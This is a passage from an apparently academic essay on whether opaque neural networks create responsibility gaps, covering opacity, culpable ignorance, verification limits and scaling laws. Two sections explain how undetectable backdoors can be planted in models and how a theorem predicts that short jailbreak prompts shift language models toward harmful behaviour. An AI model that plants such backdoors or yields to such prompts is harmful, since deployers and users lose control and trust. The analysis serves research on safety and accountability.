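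In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: secrecy, lack of expertise, and scale. All three could affect the clinic whose spam filter quarantined the patient's message. The developer may keep the filter's design secret, the nurse could not read the code if she had it, and even the engineers cannot follow so many calculations. But secrecy does not reduce what the developer knows, and a clinic that lacks expertise can hire an expert. Only scale affects everyone, so it alone could leave nobody with the knowledge that responsibility requires.

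Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* considers only opacity to experts and distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, with its specific hardware and data. Creel adds that speed does not make a process opaque, since people can study a calculation afterward. The filter's engineers could record every number it computed for the patient's message and still not know what general rule those numbers followed. The philosopher Florian Boge makes a related distinction between not knowing how a network operates and not knowing what it has learned. According to Greif, Boge considers the second kind of ignorance characteristic of machine learning. An engineer might trace the whole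 calculation without discovering that the filter treats any mention of tablets as a sign of spam.

### Which property of a network makes it opaque?

Before he helped to write the Digital Zygote argument, Søgaard asked where the opacity of deep networks comes from. He began by separating two kinds. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for the inputs it gets. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from its training data. He then considered five properties that other writers had blamed:

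- size, meaning the number of parameters
- continuity (the network computes with quantities that vary smoothly)
- nonlinearity (its output is not just a weighted sum of its inputs)
- instrumentality (its internal units do not stand for anything in particular)
- incrementality (training adjusts it batch by batch, in a random order)

His test is to take a model that everyone finds transparent, add one of these properties, and see whether the model becomes opaque. One of his transparent models is a small decision tree, a set of nested questions, that sorts colored objects:

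- If the object is red, output 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box.
- If the object is blue, output 0 for a cylinder and 1 for a box.

Anyone can explain why this tree outputs 1 for a blue box, yet the tree is nonlinear. To see this, consider a weighted sum that adds *a* points for being red and *b* points for being a cylinder, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold *t*. To match the tree on the red cylinder and the blue box, it needs a + b > t and 0 > t, which together give a + b > 2t. But to match it on the red box and the blue cylinder, it needs a ≤ t and b ≤ t, which give a + b ≤ 2t. No choice of *a*, *b* and *t* satisfies both. Nonlinearity alone therefore does not make a model opaque.

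Continuity and instrumentality also fail the test. A decision tree that splits people by whether they are taller than a certain height uses a continuous quantity and is easy to follow. A model may also combine several inputs into one internal quantity and still be easy to understand, much as we speak of an object's mass without thinking of its volume and density.

Søgaard concludes that size, by contrast, is sufficient for inference-opacity. Each further level of yes-or-no questions doubles the number of branches in a full decision tree, so a tree with 20 levels has more than a million, and nobody could say in general what it does. Size is not sufficient for training-opacity, because some very large models are easy to trace back to their data. In a simple word-counting spam filter, for example, the weight of the word "free" depends only on how often it appears in spam and in wanted mail,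 so anyone can check the weight by recounting.

A model is training-opaque when the result of its training depends on the order of the data. Even a network with two parameters has this problem, because the developer usually doesn't keep a record of the order. Søgaard exempts methods that take in examples one at a time but are guaranteed to reach the same model in any order.

The two kinds of opacity are independent. The random numbers with which training begins could, by an enormous fluke, already match the parameters of some fully trained network. The two networks would be equally hard to understand, although one had never been trained on any data. The Digital Zygote argument's facts about random training are relevant only to training-opacity.

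Søgaard's result about size needs a qualification when applied to a single decision. In the tree with a million branches, any one output depends on the answers to 20 questions, which a clerk could read out to the person affected. Each decision is therefore transparent even though the tree as a whole is opaque. A typical deep network has no such short path, because a large share of its parameters contributes to every output. For the patient's family, or the radiologist who deferred to a machine, the share of the model used in each output therefore matters as well as the model's size.

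### Reducing opacity by summary

If opacity comes from size, it is a matter of degree, and people can reduce it by summarizing. Søgaard describes this as a trade-off between brevity and faithfulness. Given a large network *f*, one looks for a smaller model *g* that minimizes

D(f, g) + λ × size(g)

where D measures how far the outputs of *g* depart from those of *f*, and λ sets how much we care about brevity. A half-page summary of a long novel has to leave out more than a full page does, and the same is true here. Existing methods tend to fail on one side or the other. Engineers can sometimes remove 19 out of 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network of a million parameters then still has 50,000, which is far too many to read. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that mattered most to the output, are short enough to take in, but researchers have found them unreliable.

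A summary good enough to explain a network to a customer may be useless for predicting its rare failures, and those failures may be what matters for responsibility. Suppose ten plain rules reproduce the filter's verdict on 99% of wanted messages. The clinic would learn a good deal from them about how the filter normally behaves. But if the filter wrongly quarantines only 0.05% of wanted messages, the rules disagree with it on 20 times that share. They could therefore miss every one of the filter's errors, including the message about the tablets. Researchers have also begun to read networks directly, and their progress has to be judged by experiment.

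### Are large networks opaque in principle?

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make the stronger claim that virtually every system that learns from a large dataset is opaque both in practice and in principle. They call a system opaque in practice if people could understand it but its size, or how quickly developers replace it, prevents them. It is opaque in principle if no human, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. They cite Søgaard in support, although he attributes the problem to size.

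They give several reasons why a system might be opaque in principle, but none establishes a limit that better tools could never remove. One is that the mathematics or natural laws behind a system may not be known yet, but "yet" suggests a limit in practice. Another is that a system may rewrite its own program while running, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code ran. A reliable log would solve that problem, and most current models do not change their parameters in use. They also point out that training settles part of the program without human oversight, and that people may not know which parts came from their instructions and which from the data. This is training-opacity, and the finished network can still be inspected.

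Wood and Rebera's remaining reason is that a network's layers may have meanings that humans cannot fully identify. This could be true, and the network would then be essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, which is relative to human minds. But we might still be able to use instruments to predict what it will do. So Wood and Rebera seem to use "in principle" for what no person can grasp, or what no person can grasp yet. They argue that people with good judgment and some minimal knowledge of what an opaque system does can use it responsibly, and they do not conclude from its opacity that nobody is responsible.

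### From opacity to excuse

Arguing that opacity excuses people requires a premise about what they must know about their tools. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) finds one in Aristotle's list of things a person may not know when he acts, which includes what he is acting on, what he is trying to achieve, and what instrument he is using. Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers have neglected the instrument. A judge may base a decision on a system's estimate that a defendant will reoffend without knowing how the system arrived at it. Coeckelbergh argues that she does not sufficiently know her instrument, and so in a sense does not know what she is doing.

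The argument for a gap would then run:

1. A person is responsible for what she does only if she knows what she is doing.
2. Someone who does not know how her instrument produces its results does not know what she is doing with it.
3. Nobody knows how a deep network produces its results.
4. So nobody is responsible for what she does with a deep network.

Coeckelbergh does not draw this conclusion. He calls the judge's conduct a morally problematic overreliance on AI, and possibly a blameworthy attempt to pass off her responsibility. He wants people who use AI to be able to explain their decisions to those affected. He thinks a system has to be transparent enough for them to do this, but need not be completely transparent, and that we should probably not demand more explanation from users of AI than from anyone else.

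The second premise also goes beyond Aristotle. His example of ignorance about an instrument is a man who thinks his spear has a button on its point when it does not. The man has an excuse because he does not know that the spear is sharp. He would have none if he knew it was sharp but could not explain how a smith hardens iron. He needs to know what the spear can do to people, and the judge would similarly need to know how often the estimates are wrong, and for which defendants.

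### Herbert and April

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, defend a more careful version of the second premise. They hold that a person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know it under the relevant descriptions. In their example, Herbert, a manager who makes hiring decisions, uses a system that recommends rejecting April, a Black woman. The recommendation results from bias, but an accrediting body has approved the system and Herbert has good reason to trust it. He knows that he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination.

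If an explanation showed Herbert that April's college, hobbies and zip code had counted heavily against her, he might notice that the college was historically Black and that the zip code belonged to a mainly Black neighborhood. He could then compare how the system had rated similar candidates. He might still be unsure, but he would know that following the recommendation could well be discriminatory.

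In a second version of the case, Herbert and the system disagree. He has read the applications himself and put April among the best three because of her work experience, her grades at Yale, a foreign language, and a period of work abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased or faulty, or it may have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, in which case the strengths Herbert cites would together count against hiring her. He cannot tell which without an explanation. Baum and colleagues argue that his choice is therefore arbitrary whichever way he decides, and that he lacks the knowledge that direct responsibility requires.

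They argue that this creates a dilemma for any company that keeps a human "in the loop" to make the final decision. If the human and the system agree, the recommendation was pointless. If the two disagree and the human's own reasons are not conclusive, he cannot decide responsibly. Their solution is for the system to give a *reason explanation*, which names the few pieces of information that most influenced the recommendation, much as a colleague would.

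The first half of the dilemma is too quick, because agreement is informative. Suppose Herbert and the system each judge correctly 80% of the time whether a candidate belongs on the shortlist, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94%

which is a good deal better than 80%. The second half depends on their records. If both are right 80% of the time, a disagreement leaves Herbert at 50-50. But if the system is right 90% of the time, it is the one that is right in about 69% of their disagreements:

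(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

Herbert would then have a reason to follow the system without knowing anything about how it works. The figures depend on his mistakes being independent of the system's, which is doubtful if the system learned from the past decisions of managers like him.

Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a track record helps where there is one. They reply that the two records may be equally good, and that it is often hard to establish whether a hiring decision was right. Both points are fair, but Herbert may still be responsible even if the records are equal. A doctor who gets conflicting advice from two equally good specialists, neither of whom can fully explain his hunch, is still responsible for what she decides. She could ask a third specialist or order another test. Likewise, Herbert could interview April, or resubmit her application with a different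 zip code to see whether her ranking changed.

The discrimination in the first version is harder to deal with. Some wrongs consist partly in the reasons for which somebody is treated badly. Whether April suffered discrimination depends at least partly on why the system ranked her low, so someone who does not know the reason may not know that she was wronged. By contrast, the clinic's patient died after her message went unread, and the harm is the same whether the filter reacted to the word "tablets" or to the time of day. Opacity therefore gives users a better excuse for discrimination than for most physical harm. A company can still look for discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, but Baum and colleagues note that developers often lack data on who belongs to which group, and that good overall statistics can hide a bias.

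### Drugs and other unexplained tools

Medicine offers a test of the second premise. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not show how it relieves pain and inflammation until 1971. Doctors who prescribed it before then still knew what they were doing, because they knew what it relieved, at what dose, and some of the harm it could do. London uses the example of drugs whose mechanisms are not understood to argue that medicine should judge AI by its accuracy and reliability. Humphreys notes a similar, much older dispute over whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens between its input and output to know that its display represents something real.

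Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defends a general view of this kind, which he calls computational reliabilism. On this externalist view, someone can be justified in believing an algorithm's output because a reliable process produced it, even if they lack insight into the algorithm. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, applies the same idea to responsibility. Inkeri Koskinen had argued that scientists cannot take full responsibility for opaque AI tools because nobody fully grasps how they work. Peters replies that it is enough if someone can design, monitor and control the tool so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Evidence of reliability can include validation tests, checks that results hold up under small changes, and a history of successful use.

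His main example is a three-year-old boy. The boy's brain is more complex than any AI system, and his parents often have no idea why he does what he does, but they are responsible if he damages other people's property. The example shows that full understanding cannot be necessary for every kind of responsibility. It shows less about blame, because parents may have to pay for a window their son broke even if they supervised him properly. Still, when we do blame parents, it is usually because they left a small child alone with something like a hammer when they knew what small children tend to do, which they can know without understanding how the child's brain works.

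Another defense of opaque tools is that in some uses their reliability hardly matters. Peters follows Eamon Duede in pointing out that scientists can use a network to suggest ideas that they then check by other means. For example, one network predicted an algebraic property of mathematical knots from their geometry about 78% of the time, which convinced mathematicians that there was a connection to look for. They formed a conjecture, found counterexamples, revised it, and proved the result. The proof does not depend on how the network worked. But responsibility gaps arise when somebody acts on an output without an independent check. The defense would apply to the clinic if a nurse read the quarantined messages every morning, and then the patient would probably have had her reply.

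#### What a track record leaves out

A person needs to know more than how reliable a tool is, because she can infer little from its track record about cases unlike those in the record. If a doctor knows that the liver breaks down a certain drug, she can expect trouble in patients with liver disease before anyone has tried the drug on them. She could not predict this if she knew only that the drug helped 95% of patients in a trial. A tool can also work badly for one group without this being evident from its average performance, as in April's case.

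Creel gives another reason to want transparency: people may have no other way to check the results. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second and discard the rest. When colleagues proposed using deep learning to choose which to keep, some physicists called the idea "a nightmare". Nobody can check the discarded data for mistakes, because they no longer exist. The clinic's spam filter has a milder form of the same problem. The clinic can check the quarantine folder, but if nobody does, the mistakes there stay hidden and the filter seems more accurate than it is.

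In all of these cases, knowing the mechanism is valuable because it helps people find out when a tool will fail. People can also learn this from trials, audits and complaints, so knowing the mechanism is only one way to meet the knowledge condition. Except for wrongs like discrimination that depend on reasons, the condition seems to require knowing how reliable a tool is and in what circumstances it tends to go wrong. Opacity defeats the condition only to the extent that it keeps people from finding that out. It may hide very little of this information for a spam filter that has handled billions of messages, but most of it for a new system in a new use.

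### Knowingly using what one does not understand

Baum and colleagues describe the usual account of why culpable ignorance is not a full excuse. A person can be indirectly responsible for a harm because she is directly responsible for the ignorance that led to it, for example if she neglected a duty to stay informed. What she should have known depends partly on her role. *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans* borrows a case from Kiener in which someone opens a door and breaks a vase behind it. He owes nobody an explanation, because people have no general duty to guard against vases behind doors. Doctors, by contrast, take on a duty of care when they enter the profession. A clinic that lets software sort its patients' messages has a duty to find out what happens to the urgent ones.

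Opacity is an odd excuse, because people who use opaque systems generally know that they are opaque. Unlike John, who took the treadmill's button for a light switch and didn't realize that he was ignorant of what it did, the developer of a deep network knows that she cannot explain its outputs. She is like a driver who sets off knowing that his windshield is too fogged for him to see a cyclist. Wood and Rebera accept that using an opaque system may be negligent if its unpredictability is likely to lead to dangers that the user can foresee.

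A person is not to blame merely because she knows she is ignorant. Surgeons used anesthetics for well over a century without an agreed account of how they work, and operating without them would have been worse. Whether ignorance is culpable depends on what the person could have found out with reasonable effort, how much was at stake, and what else she could have done. Suppose the clinic is sent 200,000 wanted messages in a year and the filter quarantines 0.05% of them, or 100 messages. In a clinic's mail, some of those are likely to be urgent. The managers can work this out without understanding the network, and checking the quarantine folder would take a few minutes a day. If they never arranged for anyone to check it, their ignorance of the network's inner workings is irrelevant to whether they are to blame.

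It also matters whether a transparent model would have worked as well. Peters cites evidence that simple, transparent models often do as well as deep networks when the data come as a table of meaningful features. Job applications can largely be put in that form, with columns for years of experience and languages, for example. Herbert's company may therefore have bought an opaque system when a transparent one would have ranked the candidates equally well. If so, it chose a system it couldn't understand and gained nothing by doing so. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays probably has less choice.

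Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that an act done in ignorance is blameworthy only if it traces back to an earlier act that the person knew to be wrong. On their view, a developer who sincerely believed that she had tested enough would be blameless, even if her belief was careless. The more common view is that she is blameworthy if she should have known better. Rosen and Zimmerman's view does create responsibility gaps, but it creates them wherever people are sincerely careless, whether they are making bridges, medicines or networks.

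Baum and colleagues doubt that developers will often be indirectly responsible for what their systems do. Even a well-tested system may go wrong when the features of a case combine in an unusual way, and they think indirect responsibility requires that somebody could have foreseen the particular output. We ask less of drug companies, which are expected to know a medicine's side effects but not which patients will suffer them. Baum and colleagues also describe a hiring system that treats a few unusual candidates unfairly, though its makers seem to have done nothing wrong, because it is fairer than human managers and the least biased system anyone could have built.

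In that last case, there may well be a harm for which nobody deserves blame. Opacity contributes to this responsibility gap only if understanding the network would have revealed the unfair cases and no reasonable amount of testing could have. Otherwise, the makers either could have found the cases through reasonable testing or would have missed them even if they had understood the network.

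## Mathematical limits on predicting and preventing behavior

Several theorems seem to prove that there are limits in principle on predicting and preventing a system's behavior. Before using them to support the responsibility gap argument, we have to ask whether they also apply to ordinary software, whether they concern typical cases or only the worst ones, and whether they rule out proofs about a particular system or only a single method that works for every system.

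### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can examine an arbitrary program and always report correctly whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a given program would ever quarantine an urgent message. Take any program M and any input, and write a new program that simulates M on that input and quarantines an urgent message only if M finishes. Running the checker on the new program would then determine whether M finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can do this for every M and input.

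*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. But *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that Rice's theorem does not rule out deciding whether a particular program has a property.

A trained network is also much simpler than an arbitrary program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI but note that an ordinary network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its input has L bits, one could in theory find out whether it ever produces a given output by running it on all 2^L possible inputs. For an email of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, that is about 10^2408 inputs, far too many to run. An agent that runs a language model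 in a loop may never stop, which makes the question undecidable again unless developers limit the number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, defends a stronger claim about systems that rewrite themselves. He argues that no algorithm, even given that such a system is safe now, can determine whether it will still be safe after its next modification. He grants that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though checking it may take impossibly long. His result is again about all such systems at once, so somebody could still prove a particular modification safe. It also has little bearing on a spam filter whose parameters are fixed between updates, since its developer can test each new version before releasing it.

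Rice's theorem applies to payroll software as much as to AI. Programmers get around it by writing programs simple enough to prove things about. If the developer of a filter could use the theorem as an excuse, so could every programmer.

### The difficulty of checking a network

A question can be decidable and still take too long to answer. One example is whether any input in a given range makes a network produce a forbidden output. For networks that turn negative sums into zero, this problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving every case would also solve a huge family of other problems that computer scientists believe have no such method. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the earlier proof of NP-completeness and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for a network with one hidden layer and one output.

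The proof works by encoding logic problems as networks. Consider the condition "A or B or not C", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression max(0, c − a − b) equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise, and a single unit can compute it. If a network has one such unit for each condition in a list, the sum of their outputs is the number of conditions that fail. A few more units rule out inputs between 0 and 1, so the network can output zero exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard hard problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 100 such networks, which the competition's organizers use to catch mistakes in verification software.

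Transformers, the networks behind language models, are even harder to check. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that, for one type of transformer with fixed-precision arithmetic, an algorithm can always determine whether any input leads to a given result, but no algorithm can do so quickly in every case. Limiting the length of the input does not help much if the checker can only try inputs and observe the outputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of tries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token inputs.

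These results all concern the worst case. A network that encodes a logic puzzle may be very hard to check, but that doesn't mean a spam filter trained on email will be. The difficulty is also not unique to networks, because conventional programs can encode the same puzzles. In practice, though, engineers can design conventional software to be easy to verify, whereas networks are usually trained without regard to this.

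### What verification has achieved

Engineers usually try to prove local robustness, meaning that a network gives the same answer for every input within some distance of a given one. When they have a proof, they call the property certified robustness and the distance the certified radius.

Consider a tiny filter with two numerical inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

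score = h₁ − h₂

The filter delivers a message if its score is above zero. A message with inputs (3, 1) gives h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 4, so the score is 1 and the filter delivers it. If each input can change by up to 0.1, h₁ must lie between 4.7 and 5.3, and h₂ between 3.8 and 4.2. The score is therefore at least 4.7 − 4.2 = 0.5, so we know without testing each message that the filter will deliver every one in this range.

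For a general change of up to ε, the same calculation gives a score of at least 1 − 5ε, so it certifies any radius below 0.2. The true radius is larger because the calculation combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which cannot occur together since both depend on x₁. Near this message the score is x₁ − 2x₂, which stays positive for any ε below 1/3. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that better methods track such dependencies. If the bounds are still too loose, a "complete" verifier splits the range into smaller pieces and tries again, which can take exponential time.

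These methods work on networks that people might actually use. One standard benchmark contains 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, and verifiers in the 2025 competition had about two minutes for each property. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for an image classifier that Kaulen and colleagues list at 3.8 million parameters. The largest network in the 2025 competition had 138 million, but it was a test problem for the tools, and nobody has fully verified it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical limit at around 10 million parameters, beyond which verifiers run out of time or give bounds too loose to be useful. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call the verification of neural networks an open problem in their report on the following year's contest, *The 7th International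 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The proofs often cover less than one might want. In one set of image problems, each pixel may change by only 1/255 of the brightness range. For text, the competition includes small classifiers that screen questions to medical chatbots. Another network first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every point in a box around several paraphrases. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the network that produced the numbers. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, so a computer that rounds its calculations may give a different answer very close to a boundary.

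For language models with billions of parameters, researchers have instead sought guarantees about probabilities. *BEAVER* (2025) computes proven bounds on how likely models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters are to produce outputs such as insecure code. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) does similar work on rare harmful outputs.

### Undetectable backdoors

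In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The network does well in every test the bank runs. But the company has built in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. It could sell this service to applicants.

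One way to build a backdoor is to use a digital signature, a string of digits that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that looks for a valid signature in the application and overrides the network if it finds one. The bank could not find an input that triggers the override unless it could forge signatures, but it might notice the component if it looked inside the network. The same method works in conventional software.

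The second kind of backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues construct it for networks with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's parameters are random and only the output layer is trained. The company draws the first layer's parameters from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret to an input reverses the sign of every hidden unit, which reverses the decision. Distinguishing such a network from one without the backdoor would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

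This does seem to be something networks add. A network's legitimate parameters can look like random numbers, so a pattern can hide among them as it could not in a short, readable program. The result also covers more than the worst case, because every input to the network has a nearby version that triggers the backdoor, and no efficient test for whether a network has a backdoor does noticeably better than guessing. But it does not show that honestly trained networks contain backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and leave open whether this second kind of backdoor would survive the further training that most networks get. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the study of undetectable backdoors to language models.

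The bank has some protection even if it cannot detect the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them. It could also add random noise to each application several times and average the network's answers, which removes any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise. But the bank has to guess how large those changes are, and too much noise makes the network useless.

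The backdoor creates no responsibility gap, since the company that planted it knew what it was doing and controlled the result. The theorem may help excuse the bank for not finding the backdoor, but the bank still chose which company to trust.

### Wolf and colleagues' theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a result that bears directly on the premise about jailbreaks. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

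P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved source that tends to produce harmful sentences, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. Treating a language model as a mixture of the two is plausible because such models learn from text by many kinds of writers. Training a model to be harmless may make α tiny but seldom makes it zero.

When a user enters a prompt s, the weights shift toward whichever source was more likely to have written it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is now drawing on the ill-behaved source are

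α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Suppose α is one in a million, and an attacker writes sentences that are each 100 times more likely to come from the ill-behaved source. The odds in favor of that source are about 1 to 10,000 after one sentence, 1 to 100 after two, 1 to 1 after three, and 100 to 1 after four, at which point the model behaves almost exactly like P₋.

In general, the theorem guarantees that there is a prompt that works, with a length in sentences of

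(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

where β measures how much each sentence favors the ill-behaved source, and ε is how close the attacker wants to get to that source's behavior. Since α appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad behavior much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. In the example above, making it another million times rarer would cost the attacker three more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Meta's Llama models. They could not extract the ill-behaved source from a model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used that instead. They estimated β at between 5 and 20 and ln(1/α) at between 18 and 30. With ε = 0.1, these values give prompts of roughly one to seven sentences. In an experiment with a Llama 2 chat model, about three sentences were enough. Other defenses in the theory only delay the attacker. If the developer generates 1,000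 answers and shows the best-behaved one, the prompt must be ln(1,000)/β sentences longer, or about 1.4 sentences when β is 5.

#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem makes two strong assumptions. The ill-behaved source must keep misbehaving after every possible text, and the two sources must remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. People often leave these assumptions out when they summarize the theorem as saying that a long enough prompt can bring out any behavior with a nonzero probability. A model that writes a harmful sentence one time in a thousand, purely by chance and whatever the prompt, is a counterexample to that summary. Its harmful behavior has a nonzero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because no part of the mixture with a fixed positive weight would keep misbehaving. Real language models do adapt to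 their prompts, so they are probably closer to the theorem's model than to this one, but that is an empirical question.

The theorem would not apply if a developer removed the behavior entirely, making α zero. This is difficult because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, and nobody knows how to check that no ill-behaved source remains.

She could also limit input length. If the limit is shorter than the formula requires, the guarantee no longer applies, though a shorter prompt might still work. But a limit of three or four sentences would make most chatbots useless. For a 100-sentence limit to be short enough when β is 5, α would have to be around 10^−215.

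The third way around the theorem is to filter the outputs, because the theorem covers what the model generates, not what reaches the user. Melo and colleagues describe a system in which a separate judge checks each output and replaces any forbidden one with a harmless default. If the judge is always right, no prompt can get a harmful output past it. In practice, the judge may be another network that makes mistakes, and "harmful" is hard to define precisely. Still, the theorem does not show that a developer who adds a filter must fail.

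The proof does not depend on the network being deep, and a mixture of two simple word-counting models would behave the same way. But the result has no close parallel in most conventional software, which does not infer from its input what kind of author to imitate. Unlike Rice's theorem, the result applies to each individual model that satisfies the assumptions. It concerns inputs chosen by an attacker, so it cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary user will see the behavior, and only testing can show how often real attacks succeed.

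If the theorem applies to a model, the developer has less control over its behavior but can foresee more of what might go wrong. She knows that someone may bring out any ill-behaved source she has left in the model, and roughly how little effort that might take. This makes it harder for her to claim afterwards that nobody could have expected the behavior.

### The Accountability Horizon

*The Accountability Horizon* is the only one of these results that is directly about responsibility. It concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence one another, and it lays down four axioms for dividing up responsibility for an outcome:

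1. Only those who causally affected the outcome have a share.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability she could have assigned to that type of outcome, given what she did and knew.
3. At least one share reaches some minimum size.
4. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose n people and AI agents form a loop in which each responds to another, and some outcome depends only on them. The paper measures each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions, roughly how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. According to the paper, no member can then foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second axiom, the shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ). If Λ is above 1 − 1/n, this limit is less than 1, so the shares cannot satisfy the fourth axiom. This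 threshold, the "accountability horizon", is about 0.67 for a loop of three.

In the paper's trading firm example, Λ is 0.621 and the smallest loop has three members, so the shares could total as much as 1.137. If Λ rose to 0.7, the maximum would be 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility would belong to nobody. None of the paper's three initial examples is above the horizon. Its simulations of 3,000 invented groups check only that the model is internally consistent.

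The second axiom does not capture what we ordinarily mean by responsibility. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The man could have given the death a probability of only one in six, so his share of the responsibility could be at most a sixth, and the rest would belong to nobody. The axioms produce a gap even though there is no AI, no loop and no real doubt about who is responsible. The paper claims that an acceptable division always exists below the horizon, but its proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, and for rare harms they usually do not.

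The step from autonomy to foresight is also doubtful. People who know nothing about what an AI agent will do on a given day may still know that a certain type of harm occurs on 30% of days. With Λ at 0.9, the paper would cap their foresight at 10%. It seems to treat an outcome as improbable when people merely lack information about the particular case, so it leaves out foresight of types of harm, which is what developers most often have.

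Under the fourth axiom, responsibility is a fixed quantity divided among the parties. Kiener's example of the car that skids in fog suggests otherwise, since the programmer and the owner are each answerable for the whole crash. The paper itself notes that courts sometimes hold each of several defendants liable for all of an indivisible harm.

The theorem also has little to do with deep networks, because its definition of an agent includes programs that follow fixed rules. The axioms do not require a responsible party to be human, so a division of responsibility could satisfy all four while giving most of it to the machines, which would leave Matthias's problem unsolved.

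## Whether new capabilities can be foreseen before a model is trained

The premise about emergence depends on experiments, because no theorem establishes in advance what a trained network will be able to do. Researchers train models of increasing size, measure each one, and check whether the smaller models' results predict those of the larger ones. This method works well for a model's average error in predicting text but much less reliably for particular abilities, and since 2022 researchers have disagreed about why.

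The premise matters mainly for general-purpose models, since a larger spam filter still only sorts mail. A larger language model may turn out to be able to write working computer viruses even if its predecessor could not.

### Scaling laws for loss

A language model's pretraining loss measures how badly the base model (the model before anyone trains it to act as an assistant) predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The model reads the first three words and gives "chocolate" some probability of coming next. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is about 2.3 if the probability is 10% and about 0.7 if it is 50%. The average over all the tokens in a test text is the model's loss, also known as log-perplexity.

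Loss falls predictably as models and their training data grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularized in 2022. With simpler letters it is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. Hoffmann and colleagues got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of data, these values give a loss of about 2.58. For one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens they give about 1.94. A developer can therefore estimate what a very expensive model's loss will be before she pays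 for it.

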